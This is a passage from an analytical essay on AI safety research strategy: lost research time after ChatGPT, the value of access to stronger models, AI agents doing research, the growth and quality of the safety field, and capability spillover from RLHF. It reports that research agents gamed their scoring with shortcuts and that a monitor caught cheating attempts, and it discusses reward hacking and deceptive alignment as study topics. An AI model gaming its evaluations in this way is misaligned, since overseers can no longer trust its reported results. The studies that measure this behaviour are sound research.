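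Nobody knows how narrow the margin will be. Suppose someone thinks that the serial work is equally likely to finish at any time from ten years before dangerous AI arrives to ten years after. Each year in this range then has a probability of 5%. Losing four weeks turns success into failure if the work would have finished in the last four weeks before the deadline, which has a probability of

5% × 4/52 ≈ 0.4%

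The loss therefore lowers the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points. The 5% is only an illustration, but the result is easy to adjust because it grows in proportion to both the probability per year and the time lost. The table gives the cost in percentage points:

| Probability per year near the deadline | 1 week lost | 4 weeks lost | 16 weeks lost | 2 years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
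| 1% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 20 |

Someone very pessimistic about serial work should use a low probability per year. If the margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight years, the probability near the deadline is 5% per year for someone who expects the work to finish just in time. For someone who expects it to finish 15 years late, it is 0.9% per year, and losing four weeks lowers the chance of finishing in time by less than 0.1 percentage points. One of Soares's critics argued that if alignment takes decades of conceptual work, humanity will probably fail anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the possibility that quicker methods are enough.

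The expected loss is also smaller for anyone who doubts that success depends on a long serial strand. If the probability that it does is 50%, the loss falls from 0.4 points to 0.2. The calculation treats every week as equally valuable, although many researchers expect the last weeks before powerful AI to be worth more than the weeks lost now.

New researchers can cancel the loss if they get the serial work finished four weeks sooner. Whether they can depends on how many independent approaches the field already has. If each approach takes 20 years plus a random period that averages ten years, a field with ten approaches needs one more to finish four weeks sooner, while a field with 100 needs about 330 more.

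## Does safety research need more capable AI systems?

Many alignment researchers expect a week of safety research to be more useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous than earlier on, because only then will they have the systems they most need to study. On this view, ChatGPT's release did little harm to safety research, as long as the weeks of research time lost were early ones.

### The case for stronger systems

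Paul Christiano, the RLHF researcher whose estimate of one to four weeks appears above, expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people have systems much closer to posing a risk (*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, 2023). He wants to study failures such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training in a way its developers didn't intend, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect some other goal. A weak model may be unable to do either in an interesting way.

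Christiano's own research ran into this problem. He hoped to go beyond RLHF with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge a hard question, and with decomposition, which splits a hard question into easier ones. He expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. The criticism of his early work that he finds most compelling is that people could have waited for larger models and meanwhile worked on methods that suit small ones.

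Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues more broadly that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, including debate, work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how methods and failures change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. These are arguments rather than test results, and Anthropic has a stake in them because it builds and sells such models. The company acknowledged that safety research on the strongest models could hasten the arrival of dangerous ones.

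### Early and late weeks

Christiano doesn't think that bringing the public reaction to ChatGPT forward by a week did major harm, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was being done each week in 2018, when he was working on RLHF. Because the field is growing, later weeks are more valuable even for researchers who don't need stronger models. By the headcounts above, a week in 2025 contained almost three times as much safety work as a week in 2022.

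Faster AI progress can take time away from safety research either early or late. If ChatGPT's release brought every later model forward by four weeks, the field would lose four weeks before the first of those models, but researchers would still have as long as before between one model and the next. If the release instead led companies to rush from one dangerous model to the next, the field would lose time late, when each week is worth most.

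Moving investment forward by a few months looks more like the first case. A lasting race between Google and Microsoft, which Christiano's critic feared most, would be the second. Someone can therefore accept Christiano's view of early weeks and still think the release did serious harm. Christiano himself thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision".

### The overhang argument

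An overhang is unused potential for stronger AI that builds up during a delay and can later be used quickly by companies. Christiano expected one if researchers held back RLHF, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly once they noticed their mistake. Slower growth in spending on training would also leave more room for a sudden increase later. He would rather see the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies could increase spending much further from $1 billion. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

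Suppose models become useful for safety research once they use a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs. If computing power per model triples each year, researchers have about two years to study these models before the dangerous system arrives. If companies catch up after a delay by increasing computing power tenfold a year, researchers have only one year. A delay that gave researchers an extra year at the beginning would then cut about one year from the end, when safety research is most productive.

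The argument is strongest when what builds up during a delay is easy to use. A widespread underestimate of language models, such as the one Christiano thinks ChatGPT corrected, can end within weeks. But if companies order fewer chips during a delay, chipmakers may build fewer factories, and catching up then takes years. A delay that also slows the supply of chips therefore creates less of an overhang than one that only keeps a product from the public.

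In the discussion under Soares's 2022 article, one participant tried to estimate the value of avoiding abrupt change. They cared most about the period between when people first understand what general AI will look like and when strongly superhuman AI arrives. They thought each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and that keeping actual systems close to what is technically possible could help lengthen it. Another participant expected people to build superintelligence before they understood how it worked, which would leave no such period to lengthen. A third asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people wouldn't bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning.

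### Why waiting could be a mistake

Soares considered the access argument in an imagined conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher says that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study, so building one sooner would help. The researcher would be willing to stop just before the work became dangerous.

Soares replies that there probably wouldn't be much time left at the brink. Several groups would make the same discoveries at around the same time. Researchers would have published most of the crucial ideas before they saw a reason for secrecy, and poor computer security would expose others. Some people would also persuade themselves that it was safe to continue. The imagined researcher answers that people could do a lot of work even in a short period, because the best scientists would turn to alignment and funding for it would grow.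 Soares thinks this helps only if very little of the work has to happen in sequence. He expects "a handful of years if we're lucky" after the first weak form of general AI, which is too little time for the conceptual work he considers necessary.

Christiano and Soares are mostly talking about different kinds of work. Nobody could have tested debate on a sufficiently large model in 2018, so losing four weeks that year would hardly have delayed that research. A theorist who needs 20 years to find the right concepts is set back four weeks no matter when those weeks are lost, and much longer by waiting for a powerful system before starting. The relative value of early weeks therefore depends on how much of the remaining safety work is theoretical.

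Christiano thinks some theorists started too early. In his view, much early alignment work matters only if learning from human feedback requires an impractical amount of feedback, but RLHF turned out to be practical.

### Some capable system or the strongest one?

Many safety projects need a model above a certain capability level, but not the best model in the world. A commenter on Soares's article gave an example from image recognition. Researchers can't make much sense of the internal parts of a small neural network trained to read handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of the parts of a much larger network trained on photographs. This kind of research had to wait for the larger network, but it didn't need further progress in AI. The commenter thought the question was which level of capability teaches researchers the most for the time it takes to reach.

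People outside the leading companies can now study fairly strong models because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, look inside it and retrain it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent models with published weights performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

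A lag of a few months matters little for most research today, but it could matter a great deal late in AI development. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four to seven months behind the strongest models can handle tasks only about a quarter to a half as long. The comparison is rough because AISI measured hacking ability and METR mostly tests software work. Even so, companies could begin using a dangerous ability in the strongest models before outside researchers had access to it.

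Studying a strong model doesn't require releasing it either. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research rather than releasing it. OpenAI's staff could also study the model behind ChatGPT for months before the chatbot's release. The access argument therefore supports building such models more than it supports releasing a popular chatbot. ChatGPT's release did give many academics a system to study, but they might have learned as much from a version available only to researchers, which would have attracted less investment.

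Stronger models are also harder to oversee, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so waiting for them could make some safety research more difficult.

### Do results from small models carry over?

If safety methods that work on small models also worked on large ones, researchers would have less reason to wait for more capable systems. Two recent projects give some evidence on whether these methods carry over, and AI agents did most of the research in both.

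In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The strong model scores 0 if it does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

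Both models were small, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' two most promising methods also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while the other failed on programming.

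Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's results by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they didn't draw enough information out of the larger model, so the method may still work at that scale. Even so, they couldn't have learned from the small models alone that the method would help so little in this test.

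In August 2026, Anthropic reported more encouraging results. Its agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those they had used. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

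Outside researchers could have done most of the work on smaller models, but only Anthropic had the unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The experiment supports the company's argument for access to the strongest systems, although the tests cover only misbehaviour that existing benchmarks measure. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvement lasts after extensive further training on other tasks.

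Researchers couldn't study how agents cheat at research projects until agents were capable of carrying them out. Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts that raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they discovered that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they sorted the solutions by which AI model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often right. Only an extremely strict limit on how often agents could submit answers helped, because under looser limits they used their submissions more carefully and still found the same shortcuts. In the August project, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

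### AI systems that do research

AI systems that can do research make late weeks more productive in another way, by adding to the work people do. But they also help capabilities researchers, so each week before dangerous AI would bring more progress in both safety and capabilities, and there would probably be fewer of those weeks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist prompts designed to get around its safety training. The model being tested decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent writes the code and runs them, and it is the same agent in every test so that differences in programming ability don't affect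 the results. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single powerful chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same agent and the same budget. They calculated a multiplier for each model by dividing the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a score by the time the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert does in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

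The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this continued for a year, an hour of experiments would achieve as much as 16 hours do now, at least on tasks of this kind. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result.

When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing model of AI progress, the median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because research at large companies uses far more computing power and has less clear goals than their tasks. If the trend did carry over, safety researchers would get more done each week but have over a year and a half less to work. The loss would be greatest for work that AI can't speed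 up, which may include much of the theory that Soares considers essential.

### Does safety gain as much as capabilities?

AI could help safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research has so few people. Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. Their nine agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour, which even a small organisation could afford. Capabilities research at the largest companies may depend more on computing power for big experiments, which cheap agents don't provide.

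AI agents already do well on safety problems that have a clear score. In Anthropic's August project, agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception tests, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The agents had an advantage because they made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

Many safety questions have no such score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the work people hope AI will do to manage AI risk gets no practical feedback from experiments and requires the kind of argument that philosophers use. A capabilities researcher can often tell whether a new training method works by testing the resulting model. A safety researcher may have to judge whether a model that passes every test would still behave well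 with far more power, and might not discover a mistake until the model is in use.

AI models are much worse at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as guessing, although it roughly matched the best experts on four of TasteVal's tasks. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The human preferences are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers agreed much less before they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues removed the less confident judgements.

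In another test, based on four alignment papers, seven models were given a paper's main finding and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Together they anticipated all eight of the further findings in one paper, but only two of seven in another. Fable 5 did no better on average than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers. Four papers are too few for firm conclusions, and a good researcher might have chosen different experiments from those in the papers.

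AI models are weak at choosing what to study in other fields too, and this would also slow capabilities research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified broad directions similar to the researchers', but fell far short on specific approaches. Jaffe and Sherburn found no fundamentally new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they examined. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

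In the most successful version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, people still gave each agent a different research direction to start from. The team improved faster and reached a higher score than when the agents chose their own directions, because agents left to choose soon concentrated on a few similar ideas. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, called setting these directions the only meaningful role that people had played in the project. If AI systems could set their own directions well, people would have little left to do in research of this kind.

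The disadvantage for safety may be smaller than the difference in judgement suggests. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither fall was statistically significant. But if an unclear goal only halves the multiplier, and the multiplier still doubles every three months, AI's usefulness on unclear problems would lag its usefulness on clear ones by about three months. This estimate wouldn't apply to theoretical questions that no experiment can answer.

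AI could speed up capabilities research more than safety research if a larger share of capabilities research has a clear score. Suppose AI makes research with a clear score ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. If 90% of capabilities research has a clear score, work that used to take one year takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 years, so progress is about 5.3 times as fast. If only 50% of safety research does, a year's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 years, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress would then fall by about two-thirds, even though both fields used the same AI systems.

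These shares are invented, but they suggest a use for the time before AI becomes much better at research. Wen and colleagues think the main obstacle in alignment is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. If better measures raised the share of safety research with a clear score from 50% to 70%, safety research as a whole would become 2.7 times as fast instead of 1.8. Researchers can design some of those measures with today's models, so early weeks are more valuable than Christiano's argument implies.

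## Does a larger field do weaker work?

Newcomers to a fast-growing field may contribute less than the people already in it, so doubling the field may not double its useful work. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo that opposed building a mass movement around AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality.

People who worry about dilution make three claims. Newcomers may be less able or less experienced. They may be able but choose problems that have little to do with the main dangers. Or size itself may slow the field, however good the newcomers are, because experienced researchers can supervise only so many people and nobody can read everything.

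These claims have different implications for the field's total output. Suppose 300 researchers each do one unit of work a year, and 300 less able newcomers each do 0.4. The average falls from 1 to 0.7, but the total rises from 300 to 420. Newcomers who choose irrelevant problems add nothing. Growth reduces the total only if newcomers use up time, money or attention that would have achieved more elsewhere.

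### A discount of 20 to 1

In Soares's model, alignment includes 900 person-years of work that people can easily divide. In principle, 180 people could finish it in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to assume 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. Of their 18,000 person-years, only 900 (18,000 × 0.1 × 0.5) would count, or one in 20. He chose the numbers as an illustration and gave no data for them.

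Discounting everyone's work equally doesn't make growth less effective. If one researcher-year in 20 is useful both before and after the field doubles, the amount of useful work still doubles. The discount matters much more if it applies only to newcomers. A field of 600 needs about five more people to make up for four weeks lost out of ten years, provided they are as productive as its present members and can do all the work in parallel. If each newcomer achieves only a twentieth as much as a present member, the field needs about 93. The technical field grew by about 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025, but ChatGPT's release probably accounts for only part of that growth.

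### Price's law

In 1963, Derek de Solla Price, who studied how science grows, proposed that half of all scientific papers come from a core group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. This core would have about 17 members in a field of 300 people and about 24 in a field of 600, so it grows by only 41% when the field doubles. If each core member's output stays the same, the field's total output also grows by 41%. Constant output is an extra assumption, because Price's proposal describes only how output is shared.

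People sometimes conclude that exponential growth in researchers leads to merely linear growth in contributions. A reader of the 2022 headcount pointed out that this is wrong, because the square root of an exponential is still exponential:

√(e^(rt)) = e^(rt/2)

The core still grows exponentially, but at about half the rate of the field. If the number of technical researchers grows by 26% a year, it doubles every three years, while the core grows by about 12% a year and doubles every six.

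The evidence for Price's law is poor. *Price distribution* (Glänzel and Schubert, 1985) worked out an exact version of the law and found no empirical support for it as a model of how many papers people publish. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) traces Price's law to the older Lotka's law, under which the number of authors with *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number with one. The review considers Lotka's law too simple as well, partly because an author's productivity changes over time.

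*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found that an exponent of 2.84 fits publications on AI better than an exponent of 2. At 2.84, about 81% of authors write only one paper, and about a quarter of authors write half of all papers. In a field of 600, about 150 people would write half the papers, instead of 24, and their number would double whenever the field did.

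The analyst behind the headcounts fitted the same kind of curve to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, got an exponent of 2.3, and concluded that twice as many authors would write twice as many posts. But this assumes that newcomers are as productive as earlier members, which is what people disagree about.

*Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out that the law also gives different results depending on how fields are divided. If AI safety is one field of 600 people, the core is 24. If it is six fields of 100, each has a core of ten, for a total of 60. The law covers only the number of papers, and their value may be far more concentrated.

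### Are newcomers less able?

The best data on newcomers come from MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kidd, who works there, doesn't see why growth should lower quality. He argues that programmes and funders can raise their standards if weaker applicants arrive, and that most talented people don't work on AI safety yet. He also expects a larger field to achieve more even if average quality falls.

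MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. One critic replied to Kidd that a falling acceptance rate proves little, since a prestigious programme also attracts people who mainly want it on their CV and learn to look like what the selectors want. The critic thought that the typical participant had become worse with each recent cohort and that half of participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed and said that mentors' ratings had consistently risen.

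An analysis by MATS (2026) supports neither side. Across four successive cohorts, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, with no visible trend, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher stayed between about 25% and 35%. But Kidd agreed that more mentors now care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, and less about knowledge of AI risk, so ratings from different cohorts may not be comparable. A participant in both the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had fallen slightly. They met fewer very impressive people in the later cohort, but also fewer very incompetent ones.

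Raising standards works only if selectors can recognise good applicants. Applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Programming test scores predicted who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. Such correlations are weaker among people already selected, because they are more alike. Still, the results suggest that a programme can't reliably pick out its best researchers in advance.

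MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded organisations that are still active. This is some evidence of ability, since employers and funders had to choose these alumni. In a 2024 survey, however, 29% of MATS alumni were doing independent alignment research, which anyone with savings or a small grant can do. MATS also warns that its 2025 alumni survey, with 123 respondents, over-represents successful people.

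### Do newcomers choose the right problems?

Most new safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences come from outside the established safety field. The team that classified these papers also searched them for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could obtain had one (16%). Papers with a tie increased 30-fold, while those without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of ties to organisations, which would hardly change the result.

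A paper without such a tie isn't necessarily worse, and it passed the same review as the others. The subjects give a better idea of what the growth consists of:

| Subject | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
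| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Seven other subjects | 142 | 6% |

The four largest subjects account for 73% of the papers. An academic can work on any of them with a published model and a standard measure of success. Scheming, agent foundations and control, which deal most directly with AI systems that pursue their own goals, together account for 3%. This share understates the amount of work on them, because much of it appears outside conferences. The field has broadened since 2020 to 2022, when adversarial robustness was the largest subject. There were almost no papers on monitoring, deception and dangerous capabilities then, but their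 number has grown since.

The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models did this poorly and that even people sometimes disagreed. It still concluded that supporters of the field should now focus more on improving the quality and relevance of research than on increasing the number of papers and researchers.

Drift towards easy problems may have little to do with outsiders. A commenter on Kidd's article said that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real difficulties of alignment and replaced them with people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that the comment referred to two mentors, and that a committee of experts had advised on the decision. The commenter later called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered, and said their disagreement was really with most of the alignment field.

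Short programmes may make the problem worse. One MATS mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can easily recognise, even when a mentor would rather they spent three months thinking. In the summer 2023 cohort, about a third of final projects were tests or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth were on interpretability. A reader of the cohort's retrospective took this as a sign that projects with quick feedback were crowding out more speculative ones. MATS disagreed, saying that the programme mainly dealt with AI systems like today's.

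### Attention in large fields

Able newcomers with good ideas could still slow a field down if they publish more than anyone can keep up with. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for this effect in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 241 subjects. They expected overloaded reviewers and readers to judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones, which would push authors towards familiar ideas. They also expected new ideas that arrive in quick succession to compete for attention, so that none has time to spread.

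The citation data fit both expectations. Papers are called disruptive when later authors tend to cite them instead of the work they built on. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, 49% of papers are disruptive, compared with 27% in a field with 10,000 and 13% in a field with 100,000. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers is also more stable in larger fields. Its correlation with the next year's ranking is 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

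Much of this difference may have other causes, since large fields also tend to be old. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans compared years within the same subject and allowed for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase would account for 0.18 of the 0.49 difference between small and large fields. *In search of innovative potential* mentions that disruptive research may also have become rarer because earlier scientists already made the easy discoveries or because researchers now need longer training.

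Weak newcomers don't seem to be the cause. In electrical engineering, the largest field in the data, individual researchers cited the most famous papers more often in years when the field was larger.

AI safety is still small by these standards, with 744 papers at the three conferences in 2025. But those conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers that year, so a safety paper that needs the attention of machine-learning researchers in general competes in a large field.

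Crowding also harms some kinds of work less than others. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), argues that tools still spread quickly if a single laboratory can check that they work, as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning did. New theories spread much less easily. Crowding would therefore do more harm to the conceptual research that Soares considers essential than to a new method for looking inside a neural network.

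### Shortages of mentors and grantmakers

Supervision is a more immediate limit than readers' attention. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality falls. Organisations therefore mostly hire people who already work independently, even when they have money for more staff. According to Kidd, fellowship applications grow by 80% a year, but the number of working researchers grows by only 25%.

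When supervisors are scarce, growth can reduce the field's output by taking up its most productive people's time. Suppose 300 researchers produce 300 units of work a year, and 17 of them produce half of it, as in Price's law. If supervising 300 newcomers takes half of those 17 people's time, the field loses 75 units a year. The newcomers have to average 0.25 units each per year to make up for this. Most will do better than that once they have some experience, but if dangerous AI is only a few years away, the gain might come too late.

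For the winter 2024–25 MATS programme, 87 people offered to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have places for only 80 fellows. But guiding a fellow for three months is a smaller commitment than managing an employee, and not everyone who volunteers is a good mentor. Organisations told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work without close supervision, so they may still need to invest a lot in the people they hire.

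So far, AI tools seem to have made experience more valuable. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers notice when an AI system has written poorly designed code, whereas junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. AI tools could still relieve the shortage by doing work that junior staff do now.

Funders also need experienced people to decide where money goes. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers and expected each to move more than $30 million in the first year, possibly more than $100 million. At that rate, 10 to 33 people could handle $1 billion in a year. But the organisation often hired fewer people than it planned, and it extended the application deadline because too few had applied. It said that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

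One commenter, who sometimes chooses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The commenter named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund hires people for a month or two to find such opportunities and distribute millions of dollars. The commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this approach works.

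Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can have room for more money because it wants to depend less on one funder, because its next project falls below the standard for a grant, or because it is waiting in a queue that staff have no time to clear. The new grantmakers would spend most of their time deciding which organisations are missing and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than assessing an application.

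So the shortage can delay money even for known organisations. It also makes new ones harder to fund, which would weaken the field if the best new ideas come from people funders don't know yet. Since then, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and now usually needs only one person's approval besides the investigator's. Twelve days after the first conversation, it agreed to give $10 million to an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff time is still its main limit. Faster decisions let the same staff give away more money, but each grant gets less scrutiny.

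### How growth can raise quality

In a larger field, people can work where they are most useful. MATS's selection data show that interpretability mentors look for mathematical ability, while those who work on control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and skills such as communication. Everyone has to be a generalist in a field of 20 people, but in a field of 600, an excellent engineer with no talent for theory can spend all her time building tools that every other group can use with little extra effort.

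People from other disciplines can also bring skills the field lacks. The institute for mathematicians is one attempt to bring them in. Policy work needs them too, since the people MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't know how governments work. A former official who has never trained a neural network would lower the field's average technical ability but fill one of its most serious gaps.

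Growth also produces new mentors, though with a delay. Kidd recalled recruiting a mentor who had published relatively little and had almost no mentoring experience, but who has since become one of the field's most influential researchers and teachers. The alumni who founded organisations have also created jobs for newcomers.

Finally, a larger field is more likely to include an exceptional researcher. If researchers' output follows a power law with exponent *n*, the expected output of the best of *N* researchers grows in proportion to *N*^(1/(n − 1)). Doubling the field then multiplies the best researcher's expected output by 2^(1/1.3) ≈ 1.7 with the exponent of 2.3 from the Alignment Forum, and by about 1.5 with the exponent of 2.84 for AI publications. If solving alignment depends on one outstanding idea, this increase matters more than any change in average output.

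The calculation again assumes that newcomers are as likely to be exceptional as the people who joined before them. One commenter on Kidd's article doubted this, because the first MATS cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and most of those people have now been through the programme. But few people had heard of the field when those cohorts applied, so the best candidates may not have been among the applicants.

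## How much does safety research speed up capabilities?

A larger safety field may also bring dangerous AI closer, because some work done for safety helps capabilities too. This capability spillover can happen in four ways:

- A safety method makes AI systems more useful, so companies earn more from them and invest more.
- Safety researchers learn something that helps people build stronger systems. Someone who wants to show how an AI agent could turn against its supervisors, for example, may first have to build an agent that plans well enough to do it.
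- People join the field through a safety programme and then take jobs on capabilities teams.
- Safety work reassures a company, its customers or the authorities, and the company releases a system that it would otherwise have held back.

RLHF is the best-documented case, and people who know its history well still disagree about how much harm it did.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. He explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he thought training models on people's judgements was the simplest plausible way to align AI. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and because a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage quickly.

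Christiano wanted to work on those failures. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it. He developed RLHF partly to change their minds.

When he started full time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback from a program instead of from people. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. The project was surprisingly successful. A first attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to continue, but in 2018 Geoffrey Irving built a larger team to try again, and it finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure for working with them because colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

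After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some members of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it to OpenAI's products, which resulted in InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021. He believes another team, under John Schulman, built ChatGPT.

Christiano still defends the work on RLHF. He thinks that researchers learn more about how it fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that more ambitious methods such as debate use the same technical parts. He also thinks that safety researchers who avoided everything useful to companies would have little practical experience when they needed it.

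### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

In the 2023 discussion, Christiano's critic thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3.

Two other OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including the model's own answers that reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF, which uses a second model to predict people's ratings. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. He concluded that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations.

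The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models or improved 003 in other ways. The training of 002 also relied on human ratings, so the difference between the models shows only what the last step of RLHF added. Users' impressions varied too. One participant, who had tried small Turing tests on 002 with poor results, found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003 but more annoying.

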